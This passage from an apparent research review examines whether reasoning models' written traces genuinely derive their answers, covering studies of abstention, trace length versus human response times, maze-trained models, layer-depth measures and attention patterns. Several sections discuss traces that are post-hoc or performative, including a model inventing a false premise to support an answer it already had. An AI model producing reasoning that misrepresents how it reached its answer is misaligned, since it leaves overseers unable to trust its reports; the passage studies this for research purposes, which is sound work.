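The model also switched answers in 32% of the ordinary cases, with one option leading for at least three repetitions before another overtook it and became the final answer. The abandoned option was usually the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. When asked what starfish are classified as, for example, the model moved from "fish" to "echinoderm". Cui and Ye report that accuracy was 34% higher when the model backtracked, which is presumably a relative gain. Switches ended at the right answer 52% of the time, so a gain of 34 percentage points would put accuracy in the other cases at about 18%,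 below the 25% expected from guessing.

These results show that a model can remain undecided when no listed answer fits, but not that it had to search to do so. A model that recognised the right answer on sight would also be unsure if that answer were missing from the list. The experiment didn't include a comparable model that reasons in text, so it can't show whether writing is why models settle on an answer elsewhere.

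### How a trace makes its answer look settled

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured how a written trace affects a vision-language model's confidence by comparing the probability of its answer with and without the trace. Reasoning tended to raise that probability whether the answer was right or wrong. In one example, the model had to read a length from a picture. The right answer was 2 inches, but the model answered 3 with and without the trace, and became more confident as the trace converged on 3.

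Their explanation is that the answer is easy to predict once the trace has reached a conclusion, so its probability measures whether it matches the text rather than how likely it is to be right. To test this, they took questions on which Qwen3-VL-8B had mentioned its answer in the trace, blanked out every mention, and measured the answer's probability again. The score below shows how well that probability ranks right answers above wrong ones, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

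| What the model could read before answering | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| No trace | 0.498 |
| Its trace | 0.141 |
| Its trace with the answer blanked out | 0.475 |
| Its trace with the same number of random tokens blanked out | 0.210 |

Blanking out the answer restored most of the lost information, which supports the explanation. This result also affects how to interpret the forced-answer experiments in earlier sections. A jump in confidence at the sentence that names an answer shows that the model has become more likely to give that answer, but the jump could be just as sharp if the reasoning relied on a made-up number.

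Sampling several responses to the same question can reveal uncertainty that disappears within a single trace. Welch and colleagues sampled ten responses to each question and measured how many agreed with the most common answer. Reasoning did not systematically inflate this agreement. When the researchers prompted Qwen3-VL-8B to reason, agreement became a better guide to correctness on three of the four datasets, but its ranking score on a pet-recognition task fell from 0.525 to 0.264.

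### Closing after real work, and staying open without any

Comparing samples also helps to show whether a particular answer was fixed in advance, or only that the model would give some answer. Suppose a model tries the incomplete theatre problem three times, assumes 10, 20 and 32 broken seats, and so answers 422, 412 and 400. The question doesn't contain enough information to justify any of these answers. But the traces are not post-hoc, because the prompt didn't fix the answers and each one depends on what the model wrote. Most of the abstention experiments detect only whether the model will answer regardless of missing information.

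Training could make a model determined to give an answer even if it does reason its way to its answers. A model rewarded for matching known answers, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero was, never earns a reward for saying that there is no answer. Pramono and colleagues suggest that rewards for committed reasoning may suppress restraint in their models too, though they didn't test this by changing the rewards.

Fan and colleagues found more direct evidence that models pick up the habit by imitation. They fine-tuned a small chat model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to undefined formulas. On school problems, the chat model then gave much longer responses and abstained less often. DeepSeek-R1 had expressed doubt in all its traces on those formulas but abstained on only 6% of them, so the chat model was learning from text in which doubt rarely changed the outcome. The experiment measured only length and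 abstention, so it doesn't show whether the chat model also picked up the doubtful wording. That seems likely, because models readily pick up "wait" from the traces they train on.

A model can also leave a question open without any written reasoning. Huang and colleagues trained two versions of one base model on DeepSeek-R1's responses, which included thousands of requests for missing information. One version was trained on the answers alone and the other on the traces and answers together. On incomplete problems based on MATH-500, the version that wrote no trace requested a missing fact 78% of the time, compared with 57% for the version that wrote a trace first. It was also somewhat more likely to request information when nothing was missing (4% against 1%). A model may make such requests without a trace because it detects the gap immediately or because training has taught it to make them.

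Contested questions, such as whether a city should ban cars from its centre, are harder still. In the experiments above, the researchers could score the model because they knew either the right answer or that the information was missing. They can't do that here. A definite opinion might follow from weighing the arguments, and a balanced reply might be a trained default that the model would have given anyway. Researchers can still test when the verdict becomes predictable. In Cox and colleagues' tests, verdicts on socially acceptable behaviour were predictable before the trace began, though those questions had reference answers. If the same held for disputed questions, a trace that carefully weighed both sides could still be post-hoc.

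## Do models spend more effort on harder problems?

If a model has to work out its answer in writing, a problem with more steps should take more text. The theatre problem from earlier sections needs four sums, but with six blocks of seats it would need many more. A model that couldn't do the arithmetic without writing it out would have to put every sum on the page. A model that only imitated reasoning could write as much about 2 + 2 as about either version of the theatre problem. Writing more on harder problems therefore looks like a sign that a model is working out its answers.

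But a post-hoc trace can also be longer for harder problems. A model that knew the six-block total at sight would still need more text to set out the sums. Total length also includes text written after the model has settled on its answer, which can be most of the trace on easy questions. Zhai and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring only the opening part of the trace that DeepSeek-R1 needed to reach its answer. That part did grow with difficulty, but most other researchers have counted the whole trace.

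### The match with human response times

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, gave people and reasoning models the same problems. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes the method. The team timed people's responses to the millisecond and counted the tokens in the models' traces, because a model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on the problem. Of the seven kinds of problem, arithmetic took the least effort from both people and models, and the ARC challenge took the most. In the ARC challenge, pairs of coloured grids show a transformation, which the solver has to infer and apply to a new grid.

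*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compares trace length with human response time. For DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between the two averaged 0.57 within each kind of problem and was 0.97 across the seven kinds, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

The correlation of 0.57 is better evidence than the 0.97 because it compares problems of the same kind, though it leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained. The 0.97 is based on only seven pairs of averages, and any measure that puts simple sums at one end and grid puzzles at the other will produce a high correlation with so few points.

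Neither figure shows that a trace accurately describes how the model reached its answer. According to MIT News, de Varda notes that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and thinks the real computation probably isn't in language. On that view, a trace's length roughly indicates how much work a problem takes, even if its text is wrong.

### What the critics objected to

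Three critical letters followed, and Hu and Wang summarise the exchange. Dujmović compared a bird with a car to argue that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism. de Varda and colleagues replied that the match is an empirical fact worth explaining, and said they were not claiming that people and models use the same algorithm. This dispute matters little here, because a model could work out its answers in a way no person would.

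Y. Hu raises a more relevant objection, that traces may be "performative scaffolding", text that affects what the model writes next without faithfully representing its computation. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace's length can reflect the effort of thinking even if the trace isn't faithful. They compared traces to people's spoken accounts of their own reasoning, which don't directly reveal it either. In defending their finding this way, they also concede that it can't establish faithfulness.

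In the third letter, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) changed the length of gpt-oss-120b's traces on six of the seven tasks, using the model's settings for low, medium and high reasoning effort. They also removed the trace. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six tasks. They argue that if the tokens reflected human-like reasoning, accuracy should have risen with more tokens and fallen with fewer.

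That argument is too strong, because a person who has just added 7 and 5 gains nothing by thinking for another minute, and neither does a model on a task it already does well. But the condition without a trace is still a problem for treating length as a sign of derivation. It suggests that the model could do about as well on those five tasks without writing a trace, although individual answers may have changed even if accuracy didn't. Hu and Wang found that the same model's trace lengths tracked human times on all six tasks in their set, which largely overlaps with this one. So length can apparently follow difficulty even in traces that the model doesn't need.

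Vankov and colleagues also found that the model wrote about as many tokens for one-digit sums as for two-digit ones, whereas people took longer over the two-digit sums. The researchers suggest that models learned from examples in which harder problems came with longer solutions, and simply reproduce that pattern.

#### Carrying the one

The comparison of one-digit and two-digit sums used only 12 problems. Hu and Wang used 168, half in digits and half in words, and compared easier and harder versions in four ways: addition against subtraction, no carrying against carrying, two numbers against three, and one digit against two. Across two models, two formats and three effort settings, the harder version got the longer trace in 47 of 48 comparisons. But the effort setting hardly changed the length of arithmetic traces, so the 48 comparisons are closer to 16 comparisons made three times.

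Carrying reliably slowed people down when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words. GPT-OSS-120B likewise wrote significantly more at every setting when a sum in digits required carrying. Hu and Wang argue that a general habit of writing more about harder-looking problems wouldn't produce such a specific pattern.

A model that already had the total might still write a longer trace for a sum that involves carrying, because carrying adds a step to the standard written method. Comparing traces for sums with and without carrying therefore gives good evidence that length depends on the structure of the problem, but it doesn't show whether the model needed to write the steps to get the answer.

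Hu, Peng and colleagues, cited by Hu and Wang, found that models distilled from a reasoning model match the time people take much less well than their teacher does, with the average correlation falling from 0.64 to 0.34. If a model could learn the pattern just by imitating longer solutions to harder problems, the distilled models should have come closer to their teacher. Yet in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' experiments, distilled models changed their answers most often during the trace. The two experiments used different questions, but together they suggest that a close match with human effort and dependence on the written reasoning need not occur together.

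### Does a bigger reasoning budget change the match?

In their main experiment, Hu and Wang tested whether the match with human times depends on the model's effort setting. They ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort. The correlations should have risen with the setting if more reasoning brought models closer to human thinking, or peaked at medium if people's effort lay somewhere in the middle.

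Within tasks, the average correlation was almost identical at all three settings, though individual correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 depending on the task and model. Across tasks, the correlation was 0.89 at every setting. Hu and Wang conclude that training determines how a model divides its effort between problems, and that the setting only limits how much it can write.

The experiment is a weak test of this because the effort setting made little difference to the traces. On arithmetic, the models wrote almost the same number of tokens at high effort as at low, and the changes elsewhere were small. Hu and Wang state in their methods that an unchanged match between trace length and human times would be uninformative if the setting failed to change trace length. They then treat that failure as a finding about how the models work. It may be one, but the match was bound to stay nearly the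 same because the traces barely changed. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive, favoring no effect only slightly.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) includes a small version of the same test on a different task. GPT-OSS-20B's correlation with human times was 0.34 at low effort and 0.30 at high effort, which is not a reliable difference. But accuracy on the third of the questions that people found hardest rose from 54% at low effort to 69% at high effort, while the easiest third showed no such gain. This helps explain why Vankov and colleagues saw so little change in accuracy, since an average over a whole task can hide a benefit limited to the hard questions.

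### Stories with a missing middle

Arthur was mainly concerned that a model might recognise a hard type of problem and write more without searching any harder. In formal logic, for example, an argument that starts "Some A are not B" tends to be harder than one that starts "All A are B", and a model could learn to write more in response to the wording alone. Arthur therefore used abduction, where the form of the question doesn't indicate how hard it is.

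Each of the 160 questions gave the beginning and end of a short story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end "they had to make it seem like part of the act." The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the worse one is that Alec jumped up in front of everyone. Between 28 and 32 of the 120 participants answered each question.

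Longer questions take longer to read, so Arthur adjusted the correlations for length.

| Model | Correlation with human response times |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.30 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B-Thinking | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | 0.20 |

These figures come from one trace per question. When Arthur sampled 25 traces per question from GPT-OSS-20B at the developer's recommended settings and averaged their lengths, the model's correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. A single trace can be long or short by chance, so studies that use one per question may underestimate the correlation.

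The last row of the table shows that DeepSeek-V3, which was only told to think step by step, also wrote more on the questions that people found harder. The difference between it and DeepSeek-R1 could easily be due to chance, so this experiment doesn't clearly show that training a model to reason makes it write more on harder questions.

Human response times are also a limited standard because they measure when someone pressed a key, not when they made up their mind. A participant might favour one explanation immediately and spend another five seconds checking it, just as a model might settle on an answer early and keep writing.

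### Mazes of known difficulty

Human response times are only a stand-in for difficulty. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, used problems whose difficulty they could calculate exactly. They trained a model of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, and nothing else. Its training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that scores each square n it might explore next as

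f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of moves taken to reach the square and h(n) is an estimate of how many remain. A* explores the square with the lowest score, adds its neighbours to the list and repeats until it reaches the goal. The training traces logged every one of these operations, so the number of operations measures both how hard a maze is for A* and how long the trace should be.

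The model learned from 500,000 mazes made by one method, Wilson's algorithm. On 1,000 new mazes of the same kind, it found a valid path 80% of the time, and its traces tended to be longer when A* needed more operations. That relationship disappeared on mazes made by a different method, with a different structure. On grids with no walls, the model found a valid path in only 5 out of 100, and on some of the easiest it wrote until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens.

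Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how hard it is. Their evidence against difficulty is stronger than their evidence for distance from the training data. Length clearly stopped following difficulty on unfamiliar mazes. But they used scatter plots to compare a few types of maze. To show that length followed unfamiliarity, they would need to measure how unfamiliar each maze was and compare that with the length of its trace.

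It is also unclear how far the result applies to large language models. The maze model learned purely by imitation, from one type of problem, and it mostly failed on the open grids. A 32,000-token trace that never finds a path across an empty grid is weak evidence of how a competent model allocates effort. The experiment does show that imitation can produce a match between trace length and difficulty on familiar problems, as Vankov and colleagues suspected.

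Large models can also write more for an easier problem than for a harder one. According to The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 300 more tokens when asked to square a number than when asked to add numbers and then square the result.

### Long attempts that fail

Even if models write more on harder problems, they may not use the extra text the way people use extra time. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, distinguishes difficulty registration, which is responding differently to easy and hard problems, from deliberation allocation, which is how an agent distributes further work after it runs into difficulty, including when it continues and when it gives up. A correlation across problems doesn't separate the two.

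The invented figures below show how people and a model could agree completely on the first and differ on the second. Suppose people and the model each attempt every puzzle ten times and have the same number of successes on each one.

| Puzzle | Solved | Person, solved | Person, failed | Model, solved | Model, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 of 10 | 20 s | 15 s | 1,000 tokens | 1,500 tokens |
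| Medium | 5 of 10 | 40 s | 30 s | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
| Hard | 2 of 10 | 80 s | 60 s | 4,000 tokens | 6,000 tokens |

Effort doubles with each level of difficulty in every column. On each puzzle, people spend longer on the attempts that succeed, while the model writes more on the attempts that fail. Pooling the puzzles would hide this. The average failed human attempt takes 44 seconds and the average successful one 35, because most failures are on the hard puzzle, which takes longest.

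Wang found this pattern in data that de Varda and colleagues released. It was clearest on H-ARC, a set of 400 ARC-style visual puzzles. The reasoning models tended to write longer traces on puzzles that took people longer, but the correlations were weak (0.16 to 0.30). Within a puzzle, people took about 27% longer when they succeeded than when they failed, while the models' traces were about 26% longer when they failed. The differences were in the same directions on a set of intuitive reasoning questions, although the human difference there could have been due to chance.

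On a third task, which tested reasoning about relationships, longer attempts were more successful for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately. But the models' longer attempts were less successful when Wang analysed both groups together on the problems they shared. Each model made only five to eight errors on this task, so neither result for the models is reliable.

#### Why people stop sooner

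Some of the difference in time between people's successful and failed attempts seems to come from people giving up. Among failed attempts at H-ARC, the fastest quarter involved a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter 79, so some people evidently stopped after a brief try while others worked hard and still failed. Adjusting for the number of edits roughly halved the difference in time.

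Wang explains the contrast with a standard account of when thinking is worth the trouble. If V(sₜ) is the expected value of stopping now with the best available answer, and κ is the cost of one more unit of thought, then the value of continuing is

E[V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)] − κ

and it makes sense to continue while this is positive. People pay for every extra minute, so κ is considerable. A model trained only on whether its final answer is correct has little reason to count the cost of another paragraph, and may keep going as long as there is any chance of improvement. Wang adds that training could also reward the features of long responses for their own sake. The formula has an implication for performative reasoning too. Once a model is sure of its answer, the expected gain from further thought is close to zero, and if κ is also close to zero, nothing much tells it to stop.

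#### Whose difficulty?

A simpler explanation for the models' longer failures is that some puzzles are harder for one model than for another. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the comparison within a puzzle is between different models. If DeepSeek-R1 solves a puzzle with a short trace and QwQ-32B fails it with a long one, the puzzle may be harder for QwQ-32B, and its longer trace would be another example of effort following difficulty. Repeated attempts by the same model would help separate the two explanations. The models were also poor at these puzzles. QwQ-32B failed 380 out of 400, which leaves only 20 successful traces to compare.

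Wang proposes a better experiment, in which researchers would randomly assign different token budgets to the same model on the same problem, sample repeatedly, and measure how accuracy changes. If accuracy rose with the budget, the long failures would be a side effect of a policy that works on average.

Failed H-ARC traces contained 0.43 more words like "wait", "actually" and "hmm" per 1,000 characters than successful ones, controlling for length, puzzle and model. These are the revision markers from earlier sections, which Wang calls hedges. On the relational task, failed traces were more repetitive than successful ones but didn't use noticeably more of these words.

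A model that writes thousands of tokens, backtracks repeatedly and ends up wrong may never have had an answer to justify. Length and backtracking are easy to misread as evidence of rationalisation because they go with wrong answers.

*How AI agents search* found a weaker link between length and failure in AI agents that look up information to answer questions. Correct answers mostly had shorter, less repetitive traces, but the differences were generally small and didn't appear for every agent.

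### Measuring effort in layers

Counting tokens treats every token as equal work, though writing "the" presumably takes less work than writing the result of a sum. Inside the model, effort might show up in attention heads that respond to difficulty, which the next section covers, or in how many layers a token needs. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured the number of layers.

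They read off which next token the model would predict at each layer, using the same kind of lens as Zahedi and colleagues, and compared that prediction with the final one. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence D, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. For token t, the settling layer is the first layer l at which the divergence falls to a threshold:

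cₜ = min { l : D(t, l) ≤ 0.5 }

A token counts as a deep-thinking token if it settles in roughly the last 15% of the layers. In a model with 36 layers, that means layer 31 or later. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of tokens in the response that are deep-thinking tokens.

In an example from GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while numbers after an equals sign settled late. This fits the idea that tokens requiring more effort settle later. But the formula counts a token as settled the first time an intermediate prediction comes close to the final one, even if predictions in later layers move away again. A token whose prediction moved away and back in the last layers could therefore count as easy.

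Chen and colleagues sampled 25 responses per question from eight versions of reasoning models on three mathematics competitions and GPQA-Diamond. They sorted the responses into five groups by each measure and correlated the measure with the groups' accuracy.

| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of tokens | −0.59 |
| Number of tokens, reversed so that shorter is better | 0.59 |
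| Average log-probability of the tokens | 0.53 |
| Self-certainty (how far predictions are from an even spread) | 0.61 |
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.69 |

The new measure did best on average, but its lead over preferring shorter responses was modest. In 12 of the 32 combinations of model and test, shortness had the stronger correlation. Correlations based on five points also vary a lot by chance.

The two measures may also overlap. If 6 of a response's 40 tokens settle late, the ratio is 0.15. Adding 40 tokens of easy filler lowers the ratio to 0.075, although the model has done no less work. A low ratio can therefore result from padding rather than a lack of effort.

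Greater length went with higher accuracy in only three of the 32 combinations, all involving GPT-OSS-120B at its low effort setting. A likely reason is that a model that writes little can still gain from writing more, while one that already writes a lot mostly adds length when it is stuck.

None of this shows that the deep-thinking ratio rises with difficulty. Models get hard questions wrong more often, so a measure of effort that rose with difficulty would tend to be higher on questions with lower accuracy, as length is. The ratio seems to measure something closer to the quality of an attempt.

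Chen and colleagues also used the ratio to choose between attempts at the same problem. They sampled 48 responses from GPT-OSS-120B, kept the half with the highest ratios and took a majority vote. On the 2025 American mathematics competition, this gave 94.7% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for the shortest half and 92.7% for all 48. They calculated the ratio from only the first 50 tokens of each response, and using whole responses did no better (94.0%). The model can't have done much of the work by then, so the ratio must partly reflect something present at the start, possibly how the model has understood the problem or which approach it has chosen.

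The method might be more useful for detecting answers fixed in advance than for measuring effort. In the GPT-OSS-120B example, the answer "13" settled at earlier layers after its first appearance, presumably because the model no longer had to work it out. If a model had its answer before the trace began, the answer might settle early even the first time it appeared. Researchers would have to rule out cases where the preceding text makes the next token obvious, since a number copied from the line above after "the answer is" would also settle early.

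## What do attention patterns show?

Attention weights offer some evidence about which text a model works from, whereas trace length and the deep-thinking ratio only estimate how much work it does. If a model takes its answer from the trace, its attention heads should put a lot of weight on the trace when it writes the answer. If the answer comes from somewhere else, such as a hint in the prompt, more of the weight might go there.

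An attention head turns the activations at each token into three shorter lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. The weight that token i gives to token j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where q is a query, k is a key, d is the number of entries in each, and m runs over every token up to and including i. The head's output is the weighted average of the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. So a weight shows how much of a token's value enters the mix, but not what that value contains or what later layers do with the result. (The attention probes that Boppana and colleagues used are different, because they are trained classifiers with weights of their own.)

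Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its weights:

H(a) = −Σⱼ aⱼ log₂ aⱼ

If a head spreads its attention evenly over four tokens, each weight is 0.25 and the entropy is 2 bits. If the weights are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. The maximum entropy rises with the number of tokens, and an even spread over eight gives 3 bits. Longer prompts therefore tend to produce higher entropy regardless of whether the model is reasoning.

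### Heads that respond to difficulty

Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, looked for attention heads that respond to how hard a problem is. They trained a probe to predict the difficulty rating of mathematics problems from the activations at the last token of the question. To test each head in the final layer, they set the output of the others to zero and measured how far the remaining output pointed along the probe's direction. A head's score was its average for hard problems (level 9) minus its average for easy ones (level 3). This method uses the heads' outputs, not their attention weights, so it doesn't show which tokens they attend to.

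In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, heads 10 to 13 responded to easy problems, and heads 7, 8, 16 and 23 to hard ones. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled reasoning model, heads 10 to 13 responded to hard problems instead. Lee and colleagues attribute the reversal to distillation, but DeepSeek built that model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, not the instruct model, so the two also differ in other ways. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed no clear pattern, and only one of its heads stood out.

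The team then doubled the output of Qwen's "hard" heads and reduced the output of its "easy" heads to a tenth. For level 3 problems, the probe's average estimate rose from 2.7 to 3.8. This is weak evidence, because they had chosen the heads for their effect on that same probe. For a fairer check, they used a second probe trained on separate problems. The table shows how much its estimate changed when they pushed the models towards "easy", so the numbers should be negative.

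| Heads they changed | Qwen | Distilled Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen heads | −0.135 | −0.653 | −0.273 |
| Heads with similarly large activations | −0.158 | +0.537 | −0.056 |
| Random heads | −0.370 | −0.073 | +0.010 |

In Qwen, random heads lowered the estimate almost three times as much as the chosen ones. The chosen heads did better in the other two models. But when the team pushed the distilled model towards "hard", heads with similarly large activations had about twice the effect of the chosen ones.

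The original probe may also detect something other than difficulty. In Qwen, its correlation with the difficulty ratings fell from 0.85 to 0.10 after Lee and colleagues controlled for topic, prompt length and the model's uncertainty about its first token. The correlation fell less in the other two models, to 0.43 and 0.29. A probe that recognises topics could predict the ratings if some topics are usually harder than others.

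Even a reliable difficulty signal wouldn't show where an answer came from. A model could register that a problem is hard and then either work it out or defend a guess. How the signal changes during a response might be more useful. The probe's estimate stayed roughly level through most of Qwen's responses and dropped at the end, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the model having solved the problem by then. If they are right, the estimate should drop earlier in responses where the model settles on an answer early. They measured it at only five points, too few to show exactly when it fell.

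### Is attention more diffuse on hard problems?

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, calculated the entropy of each head's attention weights over the input, averaged it across heads and layers, and compared it with difficulty for six open models on 200 questions each. The correlations ranged from −0.41 to −0.48.

They report a negative correlation between entropy and difficulty, which would normally mean that attention is more focused on harder problems. But they also write that attention is more diffuse on problems that fewer models answer correctly. Both statements can be true if they measured difficulty by the number of models that solved each problem, so that harder problems have lower scores. They probably used this measure, because elsewhere in the paper they sort problems by how many of 14 models got them right, but they don't state how they coded difficulty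 for this correlation.

On that reading, difficulty accounts for about a fifth of the variation in entropy. Question length could explain some of that, because Usama and Chang don't describe adjusting for it. Their full question set mixes school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations, and these probably differ in length as well as difficulty.

They also define difficulty by correctness, which is a poor guide to whether a model has an answer ready. A question about a common misconception counts as hard if most models get it wrong, even if they all produce the popular wrong answer immediately. The entropy describes how the models read the question, so it can't show whether they later used a trace.

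Usama and Chang tried to explain why different models' activations resemble each other more on hard problems than on easy ones. They suggest that diffuse attention blends the input in much the same way in every model. But on school mathematics, the activations were more alike on the easy problems. Usama and Chang suggest this is because mathematics allows fewer ways to reach a right answer, and acknowledge that this explanation needs independent testing.

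### How the answer reads the trace

After the trace, a reasoning model usually writes a short solution for the user. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines where attention goes while the model writes this solution. It tests three small reasoning models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and focuses on the middle-to-late layers.

For each token i of the solution, they took the weights on the trace and rescaled them to add up to 1. If ãᵢⱼ is the rescaled weight on trace token j, and the trace has T tokens, the centre of attention is

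yᵢ = Σⱼ (j / T) ãᵢⱼ

A value near 0 means the weight falls mostly on the start of the trace, and a value near 1 means mostly on the end. The theatre problem shows how the centre can move, using invented weights on the trace's five sentences instead of on tokens.

| Part of the solution | Weights on sentences 1 to 5 | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| "There are 18 × 24 seats," | 0.40, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 |
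| "which is 432," | 0.10, 0.10, 0.60, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.60 |
| "so 375 are usable." | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.77 |

In correct solutions, the centre tended to move steadily forward like this. Attention also kept returning to a few important places, such as the problem's constraints, the plan and the conclusion. Chen and colleagues call this combination benign self-reading. On harder competition problems, where traces are longer and include more detours, the centre still tended to move forward, but less steadily.

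Three annotators looked for the pattern in 200 randomly chosen solutions from one model, and then in a second set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

| Sample | Right, with pattern | Right, without | Wrong, with pattern | Wrong, without | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 random solutions | 159 | 12 | 3 | 23 | 3 |
| 50 right and 50 wrong | 48 | 2 | 4 | 46 | 0 |

In the balanced set, the pattern appeared in 96% of correct solutions and 8% of incorrect ones. However, the paper doesn't report whether the annotators knew which answers were right, which could have influenced how they judged unclear cases.

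#### What the steering gains show

Chen and colleagues also used the pattern to improve accuracy. They scored each solution by how closely it matched the pattern, then built a steering direction from high-scoring correct solutions and low-scoring incorrect ones. On GSM8K, the best gain was 2.6 percentage points, from 85.8% to 88.4%. But ordinary steering, built from randomly selected correct and incorrect solutions, reached 87.5%, so the new method added only 0.9 points, or about 12 of the 1,319 test problems.

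Even those 0.9 points may not all come from selecting solutions by their attention pattern, because the new method also steered the trace and the solution separately. When the team steered only the solution, accuracy rose from 85.8% to 86.6%. The largest gain was 6.6 points on a harder competition, but that was only four extra problems, and ordinary steering accounted for two of them.

The steering changed the model's activations, not its attention weights directly, so better accuracy doesn't show that reading the trace in order helped the model get the right answer.

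#### Forward movement without derivation

Attention should move forward through the trace whenever a solution restates the trace in order. The model can copy the number from the third sentence when it writes "which is 432", and from the fourth when it writes "375". The centre would move from 0.39 to 0.77 even if the model had known the answer immediately and had not needed the trace to find it.

Chen and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that the model has committed to one solution path by the time it writes its answer. That is plausible, but the pattern doesn't show when the model committed. It would be committed by the end of the trace whether it worked out 375 in the fourth sentence or had it from the beginning.

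The connection with correctness may also depend on how often the trace backtracks. If a trace backtracks several times, a clear solution can't follow it in order, and models probably write more such traces on problems they get wrong. Comparing right and wrong answers whose traces are similar in length and backtrack about equally often would test this.

The rescaled centre shows where in the trace a token's attention falls, but not how much of its attention goes to the trace. Suppose one token gives 90% of its attention to the trace and another gives it 5%, with the rest going to the question. If both distribute their share in the same way, they have the same centre. An even spread over the five theatre sentences also has a centre of 0.60, the same as the second row of the table, so the centre is of little use without a measure of spread such as entropy.

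One unusual failure bears more directly on whether an answer came from its trace. In the problem, a boy gives some of his coloured cubes to a friend, and the wording leaves unclear whether the friend had "10 red and 12 blue" before or after the gift. The model's trace went back and forth between totals of 22 and 35 and chose 35, which the dataset counts as correct. But the solution that followed treated 10 and 12 as the numbers after the gift and gave a wrong answer. Attention was also irregular, with its centre moving up and down within one region of the trace instead of advancing. Chen and colleagues say such cases are rare, and one example can't show whether the irregular attention caused the mismatch between the trace's conclusion and the answer.

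### Sentences that later steps return to

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied attention within reasoning traces. The researchers used a distilled 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten competition problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, and the traces averaged 144 sentences.

They looked for attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, which they call receiver heads. The procedure had three steps:

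- They averaged each head's token weights to get one weight for every pair of sentences.
- For each sentence, they averaged the weights it received from later sentences at least four places away.
- They calculated the kurtosis of these averages, a statistic that is high when a few values stand far above the rest.

A head would have high kurtosis if, for example, it gave most sentences in a trace an average weight of 0.01 but gave two of them 0.20. Heads with high kurtosis on half of the problems tended to have high kurtosis on the other half too, with a correlation of 0.67. The 16 strongest receiver heads also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, but the figure for randomly chosen heads wasn't much lower, at 0.45.

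Receiver heads attended most to plans, self-checks and expressions of uncertainty, including sentences that begin with "wait". Calculations received little weight, but they may still be important. A plan can determine which calculation comes next, and a model may only need the result for a sentence or two.

Bogdan and colleagues tested whether receiver heads matter by removing them and comparing the effect with that of removing the same number of other heads from the same layers. With no heads removed, the model solved 64.1% of a separate set of problems.

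| Heads removed, out of 1,920 | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. When 512 were removed, the gap between the two kinds was statistically significant, but the model had lost more than a quarter of its heads and was failing most of the problems whichever kind was removed. Receiver heads seem to matter somewhat more than others, though the model doesn't depend on a small group of them.

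#### Blocking attention to a sentence

High attention weights on a sentence don't show that it affects what follows. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept the text of a reasoning trace intact but blocked all attention to one sentence, in every head and layer, and measured how much the probabilities of later tokens changed.

In one trace, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first answered 20. It then decided to check for leading zeros, converted the number to decimal and got 19. The correct answer is 19 because the first 6 becomes 0110, and its leading zero doesn't count. Blocking the sentence that proposed the check strongly affected two much later sentences, one stating the new result of 19 and one attributing the discrepancy to leading zeros.

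This looks like real reconsideration, because an early doubt affected how the model later resolved it. But a strong link between two sentences doesn't by itself rule out post-hoc reasoning. A model that invents a false premise to support an answer it already has may still rely heavily on that premise when writing the next sentence.

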